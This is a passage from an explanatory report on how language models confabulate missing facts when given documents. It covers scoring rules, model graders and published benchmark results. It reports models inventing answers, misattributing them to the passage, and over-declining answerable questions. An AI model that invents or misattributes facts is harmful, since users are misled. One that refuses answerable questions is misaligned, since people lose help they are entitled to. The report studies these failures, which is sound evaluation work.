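However, strict scoring can penalize a model for true answers. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* itself acknowledges that many applications expect the model to use its own knowledge and supply documents only to improve the reply. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) distinguish unsupported statements from untrue ones with two scoring rules. Under the faithfulness rule, a reply is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support, so "1889" fails. Under the factual correctness rule, a reply is a hallucination only if a claim in it contradicts the text or is specific and false, so "1889" passes.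 Valjakka and colleagues are concerned about benchmarks that are meant to measure truth but score faithfulness, and do not claim that either rule is always right.

When the answer has been removed from the passage, the tester should score replies according to the instruction given to the model. If the instruction is "Answer only from the passage, and say so if the answer is not there", then replying "1889" breaks it. If the instruction is "Use the passage and anything else you know", then "1889" is the best reply, and abstaining is unhelpful if the model can give the year without the passage. If the model was given neither instruction, the tester has no clear grounds for marking "1889" right or wrong and should report such replies separately.

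The confabulation rate counts only incorrect answers, so it and the abstention rate add up to less than 100% when a model answers some questions correctly from memory. If 12 of the 30 answers model B gave with the passage removed had been correct from memory, its confabulation rate would be 18%, but its difference would still be 0.68.

A model can serve both the editor and the tourist by labelling its source, as in "The passage does not give the year. From general knowledge, it was 1889." This reply still breaks a strict instruction to use only the passage, but less seriously than an unlabelled answer would, because the editor learns that the year is missing. A tester could count it as an abstention with an addition if the scoring rules define that category in advance. A wrong year is still an error, even though the label warns the reader that the passage does not confirm it.

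Attributing an answer to the wrong source is worse than naming no source. "According to the passage, the tower opened in 1889" gives the right year, but the editor would wrongly conclude that the draft contains it. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take audio input, has a similar rule in its grading instructions that outside evidence cannot excuse an invented source.

### Grading by another model

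A large test produces more replies than people can comfortably read, so testers often have another model classify them. A simple program that searches for a fixed word such as "unknown" would miss abstentions phrased in other words. For this reason, *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) matched the exact word "Abstain" only during training and used GPT-4o as the grader for evaluation. *MedMemoryBench* searches for a list of common refusal phrases, which covers more wordings. But a phrase search could still count "The passage does not give the date, but it opened on 3 September 1931" as a refusal, even though it gives the date.

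A model grader can read the whole reply, but it needs a rule for hedged answers such as "The bridge probably opened in 1930, though I can't be sure," and published rules conflict.

- Kirichenko and colleagues instruct their grader to treat a reply with sufficient caveats or uncertainty as an abstention, so this one would probably pass.
- Under the rules of *MISHAP-Bench*, "likely" or "typically" in front of a wrong answer does not save it.
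- *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, is similarly strict about another kind of hedge and counts answers that include "many people believe" as hallucinations.
- *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models with search tools, permits hedging and guessing in its test of answer accuracy if the reply contains the full correct answer and nothing false. The guess of 1930 would therefore fail because it is wrong, whatever the hedge.

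Other information given to the grader may also affect its scores. Kirichenko and colleagues give their grader the benchmark's label for whether the question calls for abstention, with a warning that the label may be unreliable. In doubtful cases, the label could bias the grader towards finding an abstention where the benchmark expects one. A tester can avoid this risk by withholding the label.

The grader also needs instructions on whether to judge faithfulness or factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues measured how much this choice matters, using 900 answers from three small models to general-knowledge and reasoning questions without passages. People labelled the answers for factual correctness. On a subset of 300, two people's labels had a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

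With a prompt based on faithfulness to a short reference answer, GPT-5.4's kappa with the human labels ranged from 0.02 to 0.31 across the three models' answers. With a prompt based on factual correctness, it ranged from 0.62 to 0.78. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of one model's 300 answers that people had accepted, and missed none that people had rejected. Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of about 0.7 with either prompt. In another experiment with GPT-5-mini, adding more structure to the prompt made no detectable difference when the criterion stayed the same. The faithfulness rule is often the right one when the model has a document to work from, so the low scores do not show that GPT-5.4 is a poor grader. But if a tester leaves the rule vague, whether an answer from memory counts as a fault depends on how the grader interprets the rule by default.

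Graders agree with people fairly well when they only have to say whether a reply abstains. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator on 84 of 100 replies to unanswerable questions. GPT-4o did better on 100 mathematics problems in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, agreeing with people on 92% of one model's replies and 97% of another's. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, the grader differed from the majority of three annotators on 4 of 200 replies. The annotators were co-authors of the paper, but the rate was similar in an external round, with 2 disagreements in 80. Classifying the reason for an abstention, such as an ambiguous question or insufficient input, may be harder. The best grader in *EARS* (2026), a study of abstention in systems of several agents,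 reached 87.6% accuracy on 602 human-labelled abstentions.

The direction of a grader's errors matters as much as their number. All four of the grader's errors in the main *AgentAbstain* comparison, and 10 of the 16 disagreements in the search study, were replies that the grader classed as abstentions and people did not. Errors like these hide confabulations. GPT-4o made more of the opposite error when Kirichenko and colleagues tried it as a grader. It was right 96% of the time when it classed a reply as an abstention, but it missed 23% of the abstentions people identified. Those misses would inflate the confabulation rate if a tester counted every other reply as a confabulation.

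Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, found two graders that had almost the same overall accuracy but erred in opposite directions. The graders judged whether each of 2,675 replies contradicted its source text or contained anything the source did not support. Both had a balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on sound and faulty replies, of about 82.7%. The general-purpose model gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% of the faulty replies and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the sound ones, while pplx, a cheaper model that only chooses between fixed verdicts, missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%.

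Suppose a tester used these graders on 1,000 replies, of which 200 contained an invention, and they made errors at the same rates. Gpt-6-sol would flag about 188 of the inventions and 230 sound replies, which would put the confabulation rate at 42%. Pplx would flag about 137 and 26, for a rate of 16%. The true rate is 20%. A tester who knows a grader's error rates can correct for them:

> true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

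For gpt-6-sol, this is (0.419 − 0.288) ÷ (1 − 0.059 − 0.288), or about 0.20. The correction works only if the error rates come from similar replies. The replies in this comparison included summaries, and a grader may spot one invented date more easily in a short answer, so it is better to have people label a sample from the test itself. That sample should be random, because a grader's confidence doesn't reliably show where its errors are. Across the five kinds of hallucination that Liu and colleagues tested, gpt-6-sol made 69% of its errors with a stated confidence of at least 90%.

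## How often models invent the missing fact

Published rates at which models invent the missing fact range from zero to more than 80%. Some of the variation comes from differences between models, but testers have also left out different kinds of information, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing what was missing.

Few large tests delete an answer from the documents, as the footbridge test does. Most use questions about a detail that the documents never contained, such as the footbridge's weight limit, or about something that appears nowhere in them, such as a second bridge with an equally ordinary name. A model can detect that the second bridge is missing by failing to find its name, but to detect that the weight limit is missing, it has to find the right passage and notice the gap, even though the passage may contain everything else about the bridge.

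### Documents generated from a database

The largest measurements use RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating), a benchmark from the company Kamiwaza AI. Roig (2025) introduced the method in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* and tested 33 models. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) applied it to 35 models with many more questions, using 172 billion tokens.

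A program fills a database with invented people, companies, properties and amounts. It then inserts these facts into templates to produce commercial leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The same people recur across the documents, so an agent who closes a lease may also have an evaluation. The database is the answer key, so a program can score the replies without a human or model grader.

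Most of the questions have answers in the documents, but two kinds ask for information that was never in them. The first kind asks about a person or company that appears nowhere in the collection, using an unused name from the pool that supplied the documents' names. The second asks for an optional detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease without a pet clause. The right reply is "Unknown" to the first and "N/A" to the second, or an equivalent.

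The pet deposit probe is much closer to the footbridge test than the missing company probe is. Roig combines both kinds of probe in one "fabrication rate", so the results do not show which kind the models fail more often. Some questions also require the model to reply with only a number, which may discourage it from abstaining.

All 35 models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters. Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. The rates below are best cases, the lowest for each model across all temperatures and hardware tested.

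With 32,000 tokens of documents, GLM 4.5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had the lowest rate of invented answers, at 1.19%. Only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%. The median was 25.8%, which Roig gives as approximately 25%, and IBM's small Granite 4.0 H Tiny had the highest rate, at 78%. The published percentages are consistent with 126 probes asked eight times each, in which case GLM 4.5 would have made 12 errors in 1,008 replies.

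GLM 4.5 did not achieve this by declining every question. It correctly answered 97.7% of the questions about facts in a single document, so it declined at most 2.3% of them.

### Longer collections

Roig repeated the test with 128,000 and 200,000 tokens for the models that could take that much text. In the first study, a collection of 32,000 tokens held 110 documents and one of 200,000 tokens held 637.

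| | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 35 | 26 | 11 |
| Lowest fabrication rate | 1.19% | 3.19% | 10.25% |
| Models below 10% | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Median of the 11 models tested at all three lengths | 23.3% | 22.1% | 41.0% |

The second and third rows make the effect of length look more regular than it is, because the set of models changes. Of the five models below 10% at 128,000 tokens, only Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B was included in the longest test. GLM 4.5 was left out because it does not support 200,000 tokens. The last row covers the same 11 models at every length, and their median hardly changes until the final increase in length.

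All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens had a higher rate there than at 32,000, but the increases ranged from less than 1 percentage point to more than 62. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7.0% at 32,000 tokens to 13.8% at 128,000 and 69.5% at 200,000, although the model nominally supports that length. Qwen3 Next also started at 7.0% but reached only 10.3%. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the rate rose for 19 models and fell for 7.

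A good result on short documents is therefore weak evidence for long ones, so someone who plans to give a model 200,000 tokens should test it at that length. Length itself may not be the cause, however, because in these figures a longer collection also contains more leases, and so more deposits and names that resemble the missing one.

### Temperature

At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it picks less probable tokens more often. Developers commonly choose 0 for factual work, but Roig argues that this can increase fabrication.

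The comparison covers four temperatures across 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. Fabrication was lowest at temperature 0 in 42 combinations and at one of the three higher temperatures in the other 48. Roig concludes from this that higher temperatures reduce fabrication in most cases. But temperature 0 did better than chance, because the three higher temperatures would together be lowest in about 68 combinations if temperature made no difference. The comparison therefore gives no reason to raise the temperature to reduce fabrication.

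The choice of setting also matters little for most models. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, had a fabrication rate of 49.5% at its best setting for this measure and 53.0% at its best setting for overall accuracy. A plausible reason is that if a model is very likely to begin its reply with a date, more randomness will mostly change which date it gives.

Higher temperatures do reduce a different failure, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the output limit. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 did this in 2.6% of replies at a temperature of 0 and in 0.05% at 1.0. These loops barely affect the fabrication rates, because they rarely occurred on the probes in the first study.

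### Good readers that still invent

Roig uses "grounding" for the share of questions about a single document that a model answers correctly. In the first study, with 128,000 tokens of context and a temperature of 0.4, DeepSeek-V3 had a grounding score of 88.3% but invented answers to 30.4% of the questions about missing facts. That study had only about 30 probes at this length, but the larger study found almost the same fabrication rate, 30.5%.

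At 32,000 tokens in the larger study, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B had almost equal grounding scores, 91.5% and 90.2%, but their fabrication rates were 3.4% and 49.5%. A test with only answerable questions would have given them similar scores.

Models that read the context better usually invent less. In the main table for 32,000 tokens, the correlation between grounding scores and fabrication rates is about −0.7 across the 35 models, which is stronger than the weak correlation Roig describes. Much of that correlation comes from several small models that did badly on both measures. Among the 15 models with grounding scores above 90%, fabrication rates still ranged from 2% to 29%.

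Larger and newer models do not always have lower rates. At 32,000 tokens, the largest of the three Llama 3.1 models had a rate of 26.5%, the middle one 49.5% and the smallest 40.0%. At the same length, the rate rose over three successive GLM releases, from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 7.0% for 4.6 and 16.3% for 4.7. Roig attributes the differences between model families to training, but did not examine how any developer trained its models.

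Small differences between models deserve little weight, because the same model's rate can vary from test to test. In an expanded test in the first study, Qwen3-235B's rate ranged from 11.2% to 18.5% across four sets of questions about the same documents. In the larger study, DeepSeek V3.1's rate was 14.4% on one hardware platform and 6.4% on another. Roig suspects this gap came from the version of the software that ran the model, since the chips made no consistent difference to other models. Qwen3 Next's rate was 40.9% in the first study's shortest test, which had only about 11 probes, and 7.0% in the larger study.

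Both studies used only English documents, and neither tested proprietary models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. Roig ran the larger study around Christmas 2025, so its rates do not cover open-weight models released since then.

### Questions checked by a person

Lech Mazur's confabulation benchmark includes proprietary models. It has 201 questions about articles too recent to be in the models' training data, and a person confirmed that the articles do not answer them. The questions are deliberately misleading and ask for details that the unedited articles never contained. Another 2,612 questions have answers in the text and measure how often a model declines when it should answer.

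Mazur last added models on 7 August 2025, which is also the date of the project's last activity in a directory entry, MeshKore's *confabulations* (2026). The table therefore describes models that are now more than a year old. These are five of the 66 entries:

| Model | Invented an answer | Declined an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 10.9% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.0% | 20.8% |
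| o3 (high reasoning) | 24.8% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.9% | 13.5% |

Claude Opus 4.1 invented an answer to only about five of the 201 questions, but it also declined almost a third of the questions it could have answered. OpenAI's o3 invented answers more often than Claude Opus 4.1 but declined fewer answerable questions. GPT-4o mini did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so the differences between models don't come only from how cautious their developers made them.

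Mazur ranks models by the average of the two rates, which puts GPT-5 first. Like the difference between abstention rates, this average gives the two errors equal weight. The order near the top is uncertain because, with 201 questions, the standard error of GPT-5's confabulation rate is about 2 percentage points.

The rates are also higher than they would be for ordinary questions, because Mazur kept only questions for which at least one model had already invented an answer. He did this to limit how many needed checking by hand. It may put the models used in the selection at a disadvantage against later ones. Mazur warns against reading the percentages as typical rates, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing models.

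Several entries test the same model with and without extended reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it replies. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning cut the confabulation rate from 25.2% to 7.9% but raised the rate of declined questions from 14.3% to 21.5%, so some of the improvement may come from abstaining more often. OpenAI's o3-mini invented answers more often at high reasoning effort (30.7% of the questions) than at medium effort (27.2%).

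### Searches that miss the answer

Mazur's questions had no answer in the articles. In retrieval-augmented generation, the answer often exists, but the search fails to return it. Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) recorded what a model did when this happened while building *KG-Guard*, a detector for wrong answers.

Their source was a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by labelled relations, such as a link from Australia to Canberra labelled "capital". For each question, a search selected a small part of the graph, averaging about 16 entities in the two English datasets and 88 in the Polish one. The model could choose one or more of those entities or reply "unknown". The main experiments used Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in 2025.

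The search returned at least one correct answer for only 63%, 40% and 48% of the questions in the test portions of the three datasets. This gave the researchers a natural comparison between questions with and without the answer present.

| Dataset | Abstained, answer missing | Abstained, answer present | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP (English) | 39.1% | 3.6% | 0.36 |
| ComplexWebQuestions (English) | 55.4% | 11.2% | 0.44 |
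| PUGG (Polish) | 39.6% | 1.0% | 0.39 |

Across all questions, including the training and validation portions, the model abstained on roughly 35% to 57% when the answer was missing and on 1% to 11% when it was present. The model clearly responded to the absence, but the two groups contain different questions, so some of the difference could reflect their difficulty. It still answered between 45% and 61% of the test questions for which no correct answer was available.

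Every answer in the first group was wrong by construction, because the model could choose only from entities the search had returned. Choosing a wrong entity from a list is closer to answering "1929" when asked when the footbridge opened than to inventing the date 3 September 1931. The restriction also kept a model that remembered the right entity from naming it, so it had to choose between "unknown" and a false answer.

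Even when the search had returned a correct entity, about 40% of the entities the model chose were wrong. Better retrieval would have removed the cases in which every option was wrong, but not these errors.

### Newer proprietary models

*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, last updated August 2026), from the research firm AIMultiple, is the most recent outside test of proprietary models. It gives each model a very long text that includes a company's earnings-call transcript and other documents, which can mention similar figures for other companies. The model then receives a claim about a topic that the transcript never discusses. One such claim is that the software company DocuSign reported carbon emissions of 8,700 metric tons for a quarter. The expected reply is "not mentioned".

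GPT-5.5 gave that reply to 98.1% of the 204 claims, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 96.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 to 81.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 73.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini to 33.3%. Claude Fable 5 gave it to 100%, but its result is not directly comparable with the others because it had the text as a file and searched it with tools.

Not all the failures are inventions. A model that replies "no" to the DocuSign claim also scores zero, because the reply is taken to imply that the transcript gives a different figure. But the claim is made up, so "no" is defensible, even if "not mentioned" is more exact. Claude Opus 4.8's score therefore does not mean it invented something in 18.6% of cases. Supplying a false figure also makes the task more like a false-premise question than the footbridge test.

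The models also had different amounts of text to search, from 150,000 tokens for MiniMax M2.7 to 1 million for GPT-5.5, so the ranking does not compare them on equal terms. Still, GPT-5.5's score on one of the longest texts suggests that the collapse Roig saw in GLM 4.6 at 200,000 tokens does not happen in all language models.

Developers run tests of their own in which the entire input is missing. A user might write "Summarize the attached contract" and forget to attach it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, has a section on such "input hallucinations". According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card's honesty tests, Anthropic used two sets of 500 prompts:

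- In one set, the prompt referred to an absent attachment or contained a placeholder that nobody had filled in.
- In the other, the task needed a tool that the model did not have, such as one for running code, reading files or querying a database.

In the summary, Mythos Preview has a non-hallucination rate of 84.8%. Anthropic's category includes false claims about tools as well as invented text, so the rate doesn't measure only confabulation about missing text. An absent attachment also differs from a missing sentence, because when the whole contract is missing, nothing in the context suggests a particular date or sum.

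Anthropic reported this result itself, and outsiders would have had difficulty checking it because Anthropic gave the model only to a limited group of partners. Anthropic later described hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but that claim is also self-reported and covers more than missing inputs.

The other results in this section come from people outside the companies whose models they tested. That removes one conflict of interest, but Roig, Mazur and Dilmegani each designed the benchmark they report on. Roig notes that nobody has yet replicated the RIKER findings with a different method.

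### Whether restraint carries over

Five models appear under the same name in Mazur's table and in Roig's larger study. Comparing their results gives a rough check of whether a model that rarely invents answers on one test also rarely does so on another.

| Model | Confabulation rate, Mazur | Fabrication rate, Roig (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 7.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 14.4% | 26.5% |
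| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.8% | 41.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.2% | 28.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.2% | 21.4% |

GLM 4.5 has the lowest rate on both tests. The order of the other four models changes. Qwen 2.5 72B goes from last place to second, and Llama 3.3 70B from third to last. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the two testers may have used different settings. But the table gives little support for choosing a model for one task by its rank on another, even though both tests supply documents and ask for things that are not in them.

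Closed-book results are an even weaker guide. In the closed-book test by Bang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B declined most of the questions and GPT-4o declined very few. When given documents, Llama 3.1 8B invented answers to 40% of Roig's probes at 32,000 tokens, and four versions of GPT-4o did so on 22% to 38% of Mazur's deliberately misleading questions. These are separate tests, so the rates don't show which model is better, but the Llama results show that a model can decline most questions without documents and still invent many answers when it has them.

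A new version of a model can also answer more closed-book questions correctly and still give more wrong answers, because it attempts more questions. Suppose the old version answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 40. The new version answers 50 correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines 20. A user who saw only the accuracy figures would not know about the ten extra errors, and neither accuracy nor the number of errors predicts how the new version would respond to a passage without the answer.

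*HalluHard*, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, reports that models fail on obscure facts about real subjects but tend to abstain when the subject is made up. If the same holds for questions about documents, a test with questions only about non-existent people and companies will understate how often models invent missing details about real ones. Roig could check this with the existing data by reporting the results for absent companies and absent pet deposits separately.

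## How surrounding detail affects the decision to answer

Without its last sentence, the footbridge passage still includes the designer's and builders' names and the date work began. These details might make a model more likely to give an opening date than it would be with no passage. The confabulation rate on answer-removed passages alone can't show this, because the model might have invented a date without any passage. To measure the effect, the tester has to ask the same question under four conditions.

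| Condition | What comes with the question |
|---|---|
| No context | Nothing |
| Unrelated text | A passage of similar length about beekeeping |
| Answer-removed passage | The footbridge passage without its last sentence |
| Intact passage | The whole footbridge passage |

If related detail makes the model more likely to invent an answer, it should give more wrong dates with the answer-removed passage than with no context or with the unrelated text on beekeeping. The beekeeping text is included because having any document may change how a model behaves. The intact passage is again the control. The instructions must also be the same in every condition, since inviting "I don't know" in only one would itself change the abstention rate.

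Three studies each cover part of this comparison, and their results don't all point the same way.

### Wrong answers from insufficient context

Joren and colleagues tested four 2024 models on questions from three datasets, supplying web pages or Wikipedia passages as context. FreshQA asks about facts that change over time. Musique questions require the model to combine two to four facts, and HotpotQA mixes such questions with simpler ones. The researchers' automatic rater classified 23% of the FreshQA contexts as insufficient, and more than half of those in the other two datasets.

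When the context was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially when a question required several facts. But they were also right surprisingly often. The table shows the percentage of questions with insufficient context that each model answered correctly.

| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.1 | 61.4 | 59.5 |
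| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.2 | 49.5 | 49.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.3 | 40.4 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.9 | 10.1 | 37.9 |

Joren and colleagues summarize these results as 35–62%. That range covers the three larger models, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on FreshQA, but it doesn't cover Gemma, which did much worse on two of the datasets.

The prompt probably contributed to the wrong answers. Its instructions were to use only the search results and to finish with "The answer is:", and it included no explicit option to abstain.

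People had labelled 115 questions to check the rater, and 52 of these had insufficient context. On those 52, each of the five models abstained more often than it answered wrongly, with abstention rates of 50–73% and error rates of 15–40%. Joren and colleagues call these results consistent with the main ones, but the balance between abstentions and wrong answers is reversed. The models were right on only 8–23% of the 52 questions, so they may have abstained more because they had little relevant knowledge.

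### Gemma with and without context

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a Google Research post by two members of the same team, gives a more direct comparison. Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. Rashtchian and Juan suggest that additional context increases a model's confidence.

The 10.2% is for a whole dataset, while the 66.1% is only for questions whose context the rater judged insufficient, and those may be harder. The post does not name the dataset, but of the three in the paper, only Musique fits the numbers. There, 10.2% would be 51 of 500 questions and 66.1% would be 183 of 277. Even if all 51 errors made without context were among those 277 questions, Gemma's error rate on them without context would have been 18%, so harder questions can't explain most of the increase.

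Other differences between the closed-book and search-result tests might explain Gemma's results. Gemma was right on only 23% of Musique questions even when the context was sufficient, so it had trouble with these long contexts in general. The prompts may also have differed. The only closed-book prompt printed in the paper, for the smaller model Mistral 7B, includes an instruction to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. If Gemma's closed-book prompt was similar, that instruction was missing when Gemma received the search results.

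Mistral 7B was invited to abstain both with and without context. On Musique, context reduced its abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8%, but its wrong answers also fell, from 63.6% to 59.4%, because it gave many more right ones. Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in an earlier version of the paper by Joren and colleagues, also abstained less with context on both Musique and HotpotQA. Its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 26.8% on Musique but fell slightly on HotpotQA. These results show that abstention can fall without confabulation rising, but they combine sufficient and insufficient contexts, so they don't isolate the effect of a missing answer.

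The same caution applies to the most striking drop in the paper. With context, Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell to 18.6%, from a closed-book rate of 100% on FreshQA. The context was sufficient for 77% of the FreshQA questions, so an ideal model that remembered none of the answers would also have dropped from 100% to 23%.

### Why an incomplete passage can still help

Models sometimes answer correctly even when the context is insufficient, and Joren and colleagues attribute most of these answers to memory. GPT-4o, for example, answered 48% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with no context. Rater mistakes and lucky guesses probably account for some of the rest.

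The context can also supply information missing from the model's memory, as the list of actresses from *Claudine's Return* did, or clarify an ambiguous question.

Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every FreshQA question when given no context, but answered 41% correctly when given insufficient context. The web pages in that context either supplied missing information or led the model to give an answer it had already learned. Making it abstain whenever the context was insufficient would have lost those correct answers.

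### When models abstained less without a passage

Wen, Howe and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, found that several models abstained less when the passage was removed. They tested six models on three science question sets and on SQuAD 2.0, a general reading test whose unanswerable questions come with a related paragraph. They presented each question with its own passage, with no passage, or with a passage from another, randomly chosen question.

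Despite the paper's title, the result comes from SQuAD 2.0. These are the percentages of its unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

| Model | Related paragraph | No context | Unrelated paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.5 | 66.9 | 99.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 82.0 | 70.3 | 99.2 |
| Vicuna 13B | 64.9 | 60.2 | 96.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.9 | 21.3 | 84.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.3 | 55.8 | 99.2 |
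| Flan-T5-XL | 85.0 | 96.3 | 100.0 |

Four of the six models abstained less often with no context than with a related paragraph. The difference was large for GPT-4o and Llama 2. For Vicuna, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 it was less than 5 percentage points, and some of that could be chance because there were roughly 600 questions. Flan-T5, an older type of model, abstained clearly more often with no context.

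Related detail does not always make models more willing to answer, since the rates in the middle column are not higher throughout. But two features of the test limit what we can conclude from it about the footbridge.

Most unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 are unanswerable because a name or condition was changed, not because the answer was removed, so the paragraph can help a model notice the problem. For example, one question asks who moved to Hollywood in 2004, and its paragraph mentions a move to Holyrood that year. A careful reader would see the mismatch, but the question looks ordinary without the paragraph. Some of the questions also have reasonable answers outside the paragraph. GPT-3.5 declined to name "a manual application of mathematical steps" when it had a paragraph on computational complexity, but said "Calculation" when it had none. "Calculation" is a reasonable answer, unlike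 an invented date for the footbridge.

When the prompt included a paragraph, related or not, Wen and colleagues instructed the model to answer from the documents and to reply "Unanswerable" if it was not sure. When they left the paragraph out, they also removed the reference to documents, which left the model free to answer from memory. This more permissive prompt may explain part of the drop in abstention.

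The instructions were identical for the related and unrelated paragraphs, so comparing the two avoids this problem. All six models abstained more with the unrelated paragraph, by 15 to 59 percentage points. This is better evidence that related detail encourages answers, though only relative to an obviously useless passage.

GPT-4o's results on SQuAD 2.0's answerable questions are closer to what one would expect. It abstained on 5% of them with the intact paragraph, 40% with no context and 100% with an unrelated paragraph. Neither group of questions covers all four conditions, because the answerable ones have no answer-removed version and the unanswerable ones have no intact version.

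The science datasets provide less evidence about missing answers. The unanswerable questions in QASPER, a set about computer science papers, already had an empty context, and BioASQ, a biomedical set, has no unanswerable questions. BioASQ does show how much the answer format matters. All its questions are yes-or-no, and the prompt stressed "yes" or "no" before it mentioned "Unanswerable". The six models never abstained when given an unrelated passage.

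### A true statement about something else

*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu et al., 2026) tested what models do with a true statement that resembles the answer but concerns another year, place or entity. One of its 959 multiple-choice questions asks for the minimum wage in Nebraska on 1 January 1997, which was $4.25. The model receives the statement that the minimum wage was $5.15 on 1 January 1998, and can choose either figure, one of two other wages, or "Insufficient information".

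Neither this condition nor the one with no context contains the answer. A further condition tests false context by giving the wrong figure for 1997. Wang and colleagues gave the questions to six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They also repeated the test after telling the models to use only evidence about the exact subject and date, ignore outside knowledge, and choose "Insufficient information" if that evidence was not enough. The table gives average percentages across the models.

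| | No context | Related statement | Related statement, strict instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions included | All 959 | Those answered correctly without context | Those answered correctly without context |
| Correct | 47.9 | 56.8 | 7.0 |
| Abstained | 8.8 | 12.2 | 77.9 |
| Wrong, same value as in the statement | 22.6 | 29.3 | 15.1 |
| Wrong, another value | 20.7 | 1.7 | 0.1 |

The error rates of 43% without the statement and 31% with it aren't directly comparable because the two columns cover different questions. The second column includes only questions a model had answered correctly without context, so adding a true but inapplicable statement raised its error rate on them from 0% to 31%.

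Selection explains part of that increase, since some of the original correct answers must have been lucky guesses. On a sample of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues kept only those that a model answered correctly under three different orders of the options. The share of answers that repeated the statement's value fell from 27.7% to 18.4%. OLMo 2 13B also raised the average considerably, choosing the statement's value 73% of the time, compared with 16–26% for the other five models.

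With the strict instruction, abstention rose from 12% to 78%, and errors fell by about half. Most of the additional abstentions replaced correct answers from memory, which fell by 50 percentage points. The instruction forbade such answers, so abstention was the right response. OLMo 2 still chose the statement's value 63% of the time, but no other model did so more than 10% of the time.

The instruction also lowered accuracy when the statement did contain the answer, from 98.7% to 91.3%. Over-refusal explains little of this drop, because the models abstained on only 0.8% of the questions and their other errors were wrong values.

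These results apply most directly to short contexts and fixed options. The wrong value was already among the options, so the models never had to make one up.

### Taking relevance for sufficiency

A model might treat a passage on the right subject as though it must contain the answer. In an example from Rashtchian and Juan, the question is which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A text that explains what a 404 error is and what causes it is highly relevant but never mentions a laboratory.

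The high abstention rates with unrelated paragraphs fit this explanation. So do the results of a separate task in which Wang and colleagues asked the models whether each statement applied to the question. The models correctly labeled the related statement inapplicable in only 62% of cases, even though it named its own year, place or entity. They chose the statement's value 66% of the time when they had wrongly labeled it applicable, and still did so 20% of the time when they had labeled it correctly.

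Misjudging relevance therefore probably explains many of the errors, but not all. Gemma 3 12B correctly rejected 194 of 200 statements. It had answered the questions for 99 of those rejected statements correctly without context, yet it chose the statement's value for 13 of them. The models judged the statements and answered the questions in separate requests, so a model may have detected the mismatch when asked about it but missed it while answering.

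### Questions that presuppose an answer

A question such as "When did the bridge open?" suggests that the person asking expects a date, and this may lead a model to give one.

Wen and colleagues found signs of this when they examined small samples of GPT-3.5's failures. Half of the sampled failures on answerable QASPER questions involved words such as "they" or "this study", which refer to nothing without a passage. Asked "Do they separately evaluate performance of their learned representations?" with no context, the model answered "Yes". The researchers also replaced a key word with its opposite in some biomedical questions that GPT-3.5 had answered "yes", such as one about whether a hormone usually decreases in diabetes. The model still answered "yes".

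This is weak evidence about current models, since it comes from a few dozen replies by one old model. The explanation also can't by itself account for differences between the four conditions, because they all use the same question. The question could still make a model more likely to use whatever detail the passage offers. A tester could check by asking, "Does the passage say when the bridge opened? If it does, give the date." If confabulation falls sharply with this wording, the original question was part of the cause.

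### Copying a date or estimating one

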